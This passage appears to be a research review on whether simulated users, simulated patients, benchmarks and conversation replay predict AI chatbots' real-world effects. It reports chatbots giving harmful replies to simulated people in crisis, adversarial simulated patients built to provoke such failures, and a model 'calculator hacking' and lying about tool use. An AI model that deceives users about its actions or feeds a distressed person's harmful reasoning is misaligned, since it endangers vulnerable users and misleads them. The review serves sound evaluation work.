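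About 1,200 American adults either read a fixed statement or chatted with an AI for up to five rounds. Language models then went through the same procedure, some playing copies of the real participants, based on their traits, and others playing invented people. The table shows intentions to act sustainably before and after talking to the standard chatbot, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

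| | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70.52 | 72.04 | +1.52 |
| Simulated copies of them | 77.48 | 89.08 | +11.60 |
| Invented people | 67.07 | 83.94 | +16.87 |

The copies moved more than seven times as far as the real participants they copied, and the invented people moved eleven times as far. The paper's text gives different shifts (0.7 points for the real participants, 10.7 for the copies and 18.7 for the invented people), perhaps because a regression adjusted its "after" averages, but those figures make the exaggeration even greater. The copies were also greener than the real participants before the conversation began.

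The simulated participants even changed their reports of their past behavior, even though a short chat can't change what someone has already done. On a question about their use of single-use plastic, the copies' scores fell by about 21 points and the invented people's by 17, while real people's scores hardly changed. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models were giving socially desirable answers.

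All these shifts are before-and-after differences within the same group, so they aren't treatment effects. The group might also have shifted somewhat after reading the fixed statement instead. Among real people, though, neither the chatbot nor the choice of persuasion strategy made much difference to most outcomes.

The team had chosen the four persuasion strategies for the human study by running 15,000 simulated conversations and keeping the strategies that worked best. Those four had little effect on real people. Nobody tested the rejected strategies on people, so we don't know whether the simulation discarded a better one. Among the four, the strategies that influenced simulated users most tended to influence real people least, with a correlation of −0.97 between the two sets of changes in self-reported behaviour. With only four strategies and such small human effects, that could easily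 be due to chance, but it's certainly no evidence that the simulation can pick the best strategy.

Simulated users who are too easy to persuade would exaggerate the danger in a test for harm, which errs on the side of caution. But they would also exaggerate how well remedies work. A new warning that persuades every simulated patient with chest pain to call an ambulance may still persuade very few real ones. Simulated users can also react too little. In the reliance experiment described earlier, the best simulation showed less than half of people's reaction to confident wording.

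### Which arguments change a mind?

Simulated users could change their views too much overall and still respond to the right arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) looked at individual arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters use a delta symbol to mark replies that change their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

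The models matched the real poster's verdict between 54% and 59% of the time, with GPT-5.5 doing best. Guessing at random would give 50%. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several of them wouldn't have solved the problem.

Models with similar accuracy could be wrong in opposite ways. The researchers chose the replies so that half had persuaded the real poster, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of all the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. Gemini's rate fell from 80% to about 20% when the researchers asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. The same change made all eight models harder to persuade. A developer could therefore make an AI look highly persuasive or almost harmless by rewording the simulated user's prompt.

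People and models also responded to some different features of the replies. Both favoured longer replies and replies with links, but people were more likely to change their view when a reply brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24%, although there were only about 60 such replies. If a chatbot influences frightened patients by making them feel understood, tests with simulated patients may underestimate that influence.

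This is a hard test because the models had only the posters' own writing to go on, and other people might not do much better at guessing which reply changed a stranger's mind. Some posters may also have been persuaded without awarding a delta. A simulation that can't predict individual verdicts might still estimate an average effect correctly. But Chen and colleagues' results give a developer little reason to trust a simulated user's account of *why* one chatbot is more persuasive than another.

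### Sounding human and changing one's mind

One response to these failures is to build a simulated user that keeps track of its beliefs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) first measured how people's beliefs change during a conversation. An AI argued with each participant about a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the participant rated their agreement after every message. In one group of 84 people, 44 barely moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back.

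Their simulator represents a person's beliefs as a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked statements with a probability for each. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model breaks each message into claims and rates their relevance and their use of logic, emotion and authority. A formula then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. The researchers compared this simulator with an ordinary language model playing the person, and with one whose prompt described the network.

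For the *human-likeness score*, they had another language model read each conversation, along with the belief ratings, and judge from 0 to 100 how human the simulated person seemed. For *prediction error*, they started each simulator with a real participant's beliefs and measured how far its later beliefs were from those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. They also had each simulator talk to six persuaders, which were five leading language models and a naive program that just repeated either that the claim was true or that it was false.

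| | Human-likeness score | Prediction error, in points out of 100 | Rank of the naive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 15.1 | Not tested |
| Simulator with belief network | 81.3 | 14.3 | 6th of 6 |
| Ordinary language model | 64.7 | 14.5 | 2nd of 6 |
| Language model told about the network | 64.2 | 14.5 | 1st of 6 |

The belief-network simulator seemed much more human than the other two, but its predictions were only about a fifth of a point better. A human-likeness score measures how a conversation looks to a judge. A developer who wants to know how far a chatbot shifts people's beliefs needs accurate predictions of that shift, and the three simulators were almost equally accurate. The prediction test covered only 84 people and one claim, and even real people with similar starting beliefs ended up about 15 points apart, so the test may have been unable to detect differences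 between the simulators.

The choice of simulator changed which persuader looked strongest. With the language model that had information about the belief network, repeating one sentence beat all five leading models. With the belief-network simulator, repeating the sentence came last, and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive than it had with the other two simulators. Switching simulators could therefore change which model a company picks as its least manipulative.

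The belief-network ranking is more plausible, because repeating a claim is a poor way to persuade people. But that ranking comes partly from the formula, which gives little weight to a message without logic, emotion or authority. Moore and colleagues didn't test the six persuaders on people, so nobody knows which ranking of the five real models is right.

The simulators also differed in how much easier they were to move in one direction than the other. When the AI argued for giving felons voting rights, the language model that had information about the network went from 1% agreement to 93%. When it started at 99% agreement and the AI argued against those rights, it didn't move. The average gap between the effects of arguing for and against a claim was 24 points for this simulator, 15 for the ordinary language model and 8 for the belief network. A developer who used a simulator with a large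 gap to check a chatbot for political bias could mistake the simulator's bias for the chatbot's.

### A simulation checked against people

The most encouraging study, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), measured how often AI systems behave as if they were human, which is easier to measure than a change of mind. It counted 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a body, expressing empathy and building a relationship with the user. People who see an AI as human-like may trust it too much, tell it private things or become attached to it.

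A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four AI systems. Its opening messages invited human-like replies, for example by mentioning burnout and asking what the AI had most enjoyed as a child. Three language models graded the transcripts. All four systems behaved similarly, often building a relationship with the user and referring to themselves as "I". Most of the behaviours first appeared after the AI's first reply in more than half of the conversations where they occurred, so a test of single replies would have missed those cases.

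The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,101 people, who talked to a highly human-like AI or a minimally human-like one. People's perceptions matched the automated evaluation, both when the researchers asked directly and when they used an indirect measure. The experiment tested a step that most simulations assume without testing, and it shows that the behaviours the graders count can affect how people see an AI, at least when the difference between two versions is large.

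Comparing the two experimental versions doesn't show that small differences in the counts matter, and the four commercial systems differed much less than those two versions were designed to. The comparison also can't show which of the 14 behaviours made the difference. Because the simulated user's opening messages were written to provoke human-like behaviour, a developer can't use the counts to estimate how often ordinary users would see it.

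The experiment also did not test whether the simulated user reacts as people do. Ibrahim and colleagues had crowdworkers rate its human-likeness in 290 conversations, and it averaged 4.46 out of 5, against 3.47 for the AI systems it was talking to. But a simulated user can seem human without predicting people's beliefs any better, as Moore and colleagues found. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, used theirs only to draw out the AI's behaviour. When they tried other simulated users and personas with some of the systems, the broad categories of behaviour ranked in the same order by frequency.

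This study measured people's perceptions, which come before any harm. A developer could use the same design to test whether a warm, human-like manner makes patients believe false reassurance, comparing a warm version of the health chatbot with a neutral one. But the developer would have to measure what people decide to do about the chest pain.

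## Can simulated patients show whether chatbots harm people in distress?

A developer can ask healthy volunteers to imagine chest pain and say what they would do, but asking them to imagine being suicidal would reveal little about what a suicidal person does. Testing a possibly harmful chatbot on people in crisis would be as unethical as testing one on people with real chest pain. Testers therefore have the best reasons to use simulated patients in mental health, but they also have very little human data there to check the simulation against.

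### Why testers simulate people in crisis

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend before she died by suicide. One death can't show whether a better chatbot would have saved her, and a trial comparing suicide rates between chatbots would have to be enormous. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 would die by suicide within a year, and that a bad chatbot doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each arm, and the bad chatbot would cause about 23 deaths during the trial.

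Researchers don't know how common the milder harms are either. In August 2026, Alexander Diel and colleagues published a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). They listed 22 types of harm but couldn't say how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

Simulated patients are a cheaper version of a method medical schools have long used, in which actors play patients. Developers could hire actors instead, but a bad session would not harm an actor, and Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that no study has shown that assessments with actors can detect or predict harm caused by treatment.

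### Building a patient in distress

Four teams published systems of this kind in 2026. Two of them built patients whose job is to provoke the chatbot.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, which tests chatbots with 30 simulated patients. Each patient has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six things a person might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance, permission to do something risky or someone to depend on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays every patient, with instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a failure. The conversation ends when the simulated patient judges that the chatbot has failed, or after ten turns.

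In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) search harder for harmful behaviours in an AI counsellor. They cover 28, such as making clients doubt their own perceptions or depend on the counsellor. If a conversation doesn't produce the behaviour they are looking for, they use another model to identify the reason and rewrite the simulated client's instructions, up to five times.

The other two teams modeled the patient's psychology in more detail. Steenstra and colleagues simulated 15 people with alcohol use disorder. After each message from the AI therapist, the model playing the patient records how the patient interprets it, updates ten ratings from 1 to 5 (hopelessness and craving, for example) and chooses a way of coping before replying. Each patient has up to four weekly sessions. Between sessions, a language model writes a journal of the patient's week and determines whether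 the patient relapsed, quit treatment, attempted suicide or died.

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents the patient as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about his problems, which isolates him, and the isolation makes him more anxious. One model builds the network from a short profile and another plays the patient. Some links stay hidden until something in the conversation triggers them. During training, the first model reconstructs the network from the finished conversation, and the second scores higher the more closely the reconstruction matches the original. Because the score only measures how well the conversation fits the network, it can't show that the network fits any real patient. The source material comes from 516 published psychotherapy cases, but GPT-5 wrote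 the networks used for training.

### What the chatbots did

SIM-VAIL produced 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour was common and tended to increase as the conversation went on. It was worst with simulated psychosis and mania, and much less common when a simulated healthy adult made the same six kinds of request. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02).

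Claude models had also played the patients and graded the conversations, so the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues say this rules out favouritism, but they compared the new score with the other chatbots' old ones, which might also have changed with GPT-5 in both roles.

They also took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points better than without the change. The improvement is small, but a developer could use this result to decide where to intervene.

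Lee and colleagues report much more alarming results. The eight chatbots they tested failed in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, but these figures measure how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. On the first attempt, the rates were 52.9% to 87.3%. With repeated attempts, even an attacker who succeeds on 40% of independent tries will succeed at least once in five tries 92% of the time. The threshold for failure was also low, because any score of 2 or more out of 5 counted as clinically significant, and a 2 meant "minimal concern" in the grader's instructions.

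Li and colleagues ran long conversations between 42 simulated users and three chatbots. GPT-4o had the highest risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. The chatbots' failures, which included agreeing with harmful reasoning and giving bad advice, resembled those that psychologists had found by playing vulnerable users themselves.

### Three meanings of "validated"

When a team says that clinicians validated its simulation, it could mean that the clinicians found the simulated patients believable or agreed with the grader. Readers might think it means that real patients fared as the simulation predicted, which is the evidence medical researchers would ask for.

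| System | Believable patients | Agreement with the grader | Real patients fared as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 4.15 out of 5, from 27 doctors | Correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors | Not tested |
| Steenstra and colleagues | 3.77 out of 5, from nine clinicians and students | 93% accuracy in spotting a crisis, on 40 constructed statements | Not tested |
| MHSafeEval | Used existing client profiles | Kappa of 0.33 and 0.39 with two experts | Not tested |
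| SimAI | 4.60 out of 5, from 30 professionals and trainees | Used another team's scoring method | Not tested |

In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors judged whether a real person might write the simulated patients' messages, and they called only 1% of the messages clearly artificial. They saw just one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a patient changed over ten turns as a real one would. Seventeen of the doctors didn't give a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist.

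SimAI had a more demanding test. Each clinician or trainee wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew how to treat, then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each. They rated SimAI's version the most authentic on average, and one rater praised its short, exhausted answers. It was less consistent in its role than the best rival, perhaps because its behaviour varied more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings don't establish that the network matches what drives real patients.

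Steenstra and colleagues also had their simulated patients fill in clinical questionnaires. The patients' hopelessness scores correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the levels the researchers had assigned. But the instructions given to the model simulating the patients included those levels, so the test mostly shows that the model can follow instructions.

The grader's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors' ratings, higher than the 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. If the doctors' disagreements were random, averaging the ratings of many doctors would largely cancel them out, and the grader's correlation with that average would be about 0.77. One of SIM-VAIL's own psychiatrists also agreed fairly well with the grader on whole conversations.

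Some of the failures that MHSafeEval counts are probably false alarms, because its grader did worse than its 80% to 87% agreement with two experts suggests. The published rates imply that one expert considered 82 of 91 replies harmful, so a grader that called every reply harmful would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time. Of the nine replies this expert considered harmless, the grader called five harmful, and of the 23 the other expert considered harmless, it called 14 harmful. When Lee and colleagues had a second language model grade the replies, it agreed with the first on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on the chatbot.

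Even if a grader agreed perfectly with clinicians, that would only show that it can predict a clinician's opinion of a reply. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. A transcript shows whether the chatbot gave a helpline number, but not whether anyone called it.

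**Outcomes.** Only Steenstra and colleagues simulated what happened to patients afterwards. They compared five sources of help, each with 30 courses of treatment, and added a deliberately cruel AI therapist as a check. Every simulated patient quit after one session with the cruel therapist, so the system can at least recognise abuse. These are the results for the others:

| Source of help | Adverse outcomes | Suicides |
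|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with minimal instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini with therapy instructions | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with therapy instructions | 362 | 1 |
| Government booklet about drinking | 489 | 4 |

There were 13 simulated suicides in 150 courses of at most four weeks, a rate that would be catastrophic in a real clinic. Four of them came after the simulated patient read an official health booklet, which also had more adverse outcomes than any chatbot. It is far more likely that the language model generates too many bad outcomes for people with drinking problems than that the booklet is extremely dangerous, so the absolute numbers can't be used to estimate risk.

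The comparisons between chatbots might still be right, as in Simulation B of the chest-pain experiment, but nobody has checked them. They also depend on the outcome measured. The therapy instructions raised ChatGPT's adverse outcomes by two-thirds, while suicides fell from three to one, a difference that could easily be chance. The nine raters gave the simulated journals and outcomes their highest mark for realism, 4.27 out of 5, but a simulation can produce a plausible story about one patient and still get the frequencies badly wrong.

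### What happened to real users

Researchers can't ethically run a trial designed to find out whether a chatbot harms people in distress, but they can run some other trials with them. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Half could use it for four weeks while the rest waited, and staff monitored the conversations. Symptoms improved more among those with the chatbot. The trial was far too small to detect an effect on rare outcomes such as suicide, and it provides little evidence about chatbots that nobody supervises.

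OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest trial here on loneliness and dependence, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

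On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. Since everyone used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because they chose how long to chat and lonely people may chat more.

The random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of the chatbot's design. People who used a warm, expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than text users, on a scale from 1 to 5, though one might expect such a voice to make people more dependent. They also scored 0.03 points lower on loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent, so a single risk score couldn't have predicted both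 effects.

These comparisons are also flawed because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent chatting, which the assigned version had itself affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people with equal usage can therefore mean comparing different kinds of people, as it does when researchers compare patients with equal surrogate readings. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users.

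*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, adds that people who were already highly dependent improved more with the engaging voice than with text. It also examines ordinary use through an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Very heavy use was again associated with more signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional conversations. Developers can use records like these to see which situations occur and how often, but not whether the chatbot caused them.

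None of the four teams checked its simulation against these results. A team could do so by running simulated users through the trial's nine conditions and predicting the differences in loneliness and dependence. This would be a hard test because the effects of the engaging voice are only 1 to 3 points when converted to a 100-point scale, while the digital twins described earlier missed average human answers by 8.6 points. A text-only simulation would also miss any effect of the voice itself. And because the participants were ordinary adults with moderate loneliness, a simulation that passed would still need separate validation for people who are suicidal or psychotic.

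### Acting on a dangerous reply

In a conversation from Steenstra and colleagues' study, a simulated patient described his mind as a "torture machine". Character.AI's "Psychologist" chatbot praised the metaphor, then told him that the torture machine existed because his "life machine" was still going. The patient asked whether the only way to stop the torture machine was to stop the life machine.

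Steenstra and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether this patient was realistic, because the chatbot wrote those words and could write them to a person. A clinician can see the danger by reading the transcript, without trusting the grader or the simulated journal. Waiting for evidence that such replies harm real patients would mean letting some be harmed first. This is a strong argument for repairing the chatbot and, if the replies are dangerous enough, for keeping it off the market.

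Finding a chatbot's failure with simulated patients doesn't show that fixing it will help people. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic, to reduce openly harmful replies, could make people more dependent on it. A chatbot that responds to every sad message with a helpline number might drive away someone who had finally started to talk. Developers also can't fix everything at once, and a test that nearly every chatbot fails does little to help them decide which failures matter most.

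The best reason to take a clean result seriously is that these simulated patients are unusually difficult. If they try to provoke a dangerous reply in thousands of conversations and never get one, the chatbot probably resists that kind of provocation. But SIM-VAIL held only 90 conversations with each chatbot. Even if none had produced a dangerous reply, the true failure rate in such conversations could plausibly have been as high as 3%. SIM-VAIL also tested the models without the memory and safety filters of the products people use.

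Real patients may be difficult in other ways. Someone in crisis may mention only that they can't sleep, just as people in the Oxford medical trial left out important symptoms. Rottenberg hid her thoughts from everyone except the chatbot, but other people may hide theirs from the chatbot too. Steenstra and colleagues describe their system as a way to find failures before any trial with people, and say that passing it isn't enough to prove a chatbot is safe.

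## Do benchmarks and replayed conversations predict outcomes better?

Developers also use benchmarks and replayed conversations as proxies, neither of which requires a simulated person. Researchers have compared both with later results from real people or real use, but nobody has done this for the simulated patients in distress.

### Biology tests and the laboratory

AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The size of this danger depends on a treatment effect, which is how much more a novice can do with the chatbot than with an ordinary web search. Measuring that effect takes months, so companies also look at how well their models answer expert-level questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities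 Test, which asks for help with practical laboratory problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use that knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult written and computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. People who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with the models also beat experts working without AI. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, as in the Oxford medical trial.

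All of this happened on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory with models from the same period. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without human guidance on tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and to leading models from three companies, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

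| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the trial's designers | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, although both the designers and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, so the team also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI therefore probably helped a little, but much less than it had helped Zhang and colleagues' novices on paper.

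Hong and colleagues suggest that experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task, which began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 ended up with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count, so lack of manual skill was a smaller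 obstacle than it had seemed.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find a larger effect. This is plausible, but their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and only another trial can show how many more novices would succeed.

The benchmark overstated the danger from mid-2025 models, erring on the side of caution. But a ranking against experts could also miss an increase in danger. If a model already outscores 94% of experts, its successor can't rank much higher, even if it helps novices far more.

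### Software developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar comparison for software. Early-2025 models did well on programming benchmarks, and earlier experiments with set exercises had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI.

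| Estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers worked more slowly with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. If a tester had asked flawless simulated developers how much the AI had helped, they would have given the same answer, and the tester would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

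*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out of the study.

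Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its new data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

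A proxy can go out of date in less than a year, and so can the human experiment that would correct it. Once people depend on a product, it is hard to find a representative group willing to go without it. The developer of a health chatbot would therefore have the best chance of running an unbiased comparison of people with and without it before launch.

One way around the problem is to compare two AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't include a group without AI.

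The kind of task also matters. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) had 673 IT apprentices in Germany do set tasks with or without AI. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. An apprentice doing an unfamiliar exercise has much more to gain from AI than an expert working on a project they know well, so neither trial could have stood in for the other.

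A company can estimate individual productivity correctly and still misjudge its overall output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI tools raised coding productivity without a matching rise in output. When AI agents wrote the code, colleagues took longer to review it and sent more of it back.

Newer models haven't closed the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which top Epoch's benchmark index.

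### Forecasting a model's behaviour from old conversations

Benchmarks leave out how people really write to a chatbot. Replay uses their actual messages. OpenAI's version, *deployment simulation*, is the most thoroughly checked automated proxy in this field, because its developers forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then compared the forecasts with real use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

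1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a user's message, keeping everything before it. This opening is the *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the grader, another language model that looks for each of them. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
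5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and, retrospectively, for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 behaviours, including producing hateful content, lying about search results and encouraging emotional dependence.

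The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The team therefore made its final forecasts without having seen the results, but it made some of them after the release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of a change right. OpenAI usually collects difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave and checks whether the new model does better or worse on them. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replayed conversations predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

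The methods disagreed in five cases, and replay was right every time. In three of those cases, all about extremist content, the difficult prompts hadn't drawn any bad replies from the models, so they couldn't predict a change. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Replay still looks better, but the advantage comes from very few cases. When smaller changes are included, replay got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

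Replay can also predict how often each behaviour will occur. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might be forecast at 15 or about 7. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 1 to 2 the same as one from 100 to 200.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others. A forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common, as a simulated respondent can by knowing which survey statements most people agree with. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that it would behave exactly like its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

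The assumption of no change is the right thing to beat, because it costs nothing. Replay was closer to the truth for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but by the measure the team had chosen in advance it was no better overall (P = 0.66). These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
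| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and OpenAI could have used it to see in advance that the rate would triple. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted, while the assumption of no change was off by a factor of only about 3. The error on emotional reliance matters more to anyone worried about vulnerable users, because the forecast was for a slight fall and the real rate rose two and a half times.

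Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better when a behaviour's rate changed a lot. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 among the rest. Large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model, but the company can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much, so it can't trust the forecasts only in those cases.

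The closest equivalent to medicine's trial-level association is the correlation between the sizes of predicted and real changes. For the 27 changes in forbidden content that Williams and colleagues list, it is about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale (R² below 0.4). Some of the rates behind these changes depend on a handful of replies, so chance may partly explain why the correlation is weak. Every new release adds another set of comparisons, much as every finished drug trial adds to the evidence on a surrogate.

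### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the test setup differs from the real product (*environment error*), or because people talk to the new model differently than they talked to the old one (*prefix error*). To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had real users, then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves on prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, and r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate on prefixes from its own. Then

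environment error: r(5.4 → 5.4) compared with GPT-5.4's real rate

prefix error: r(5.4 → 5.2) compared with r(5.4 → 5.4)

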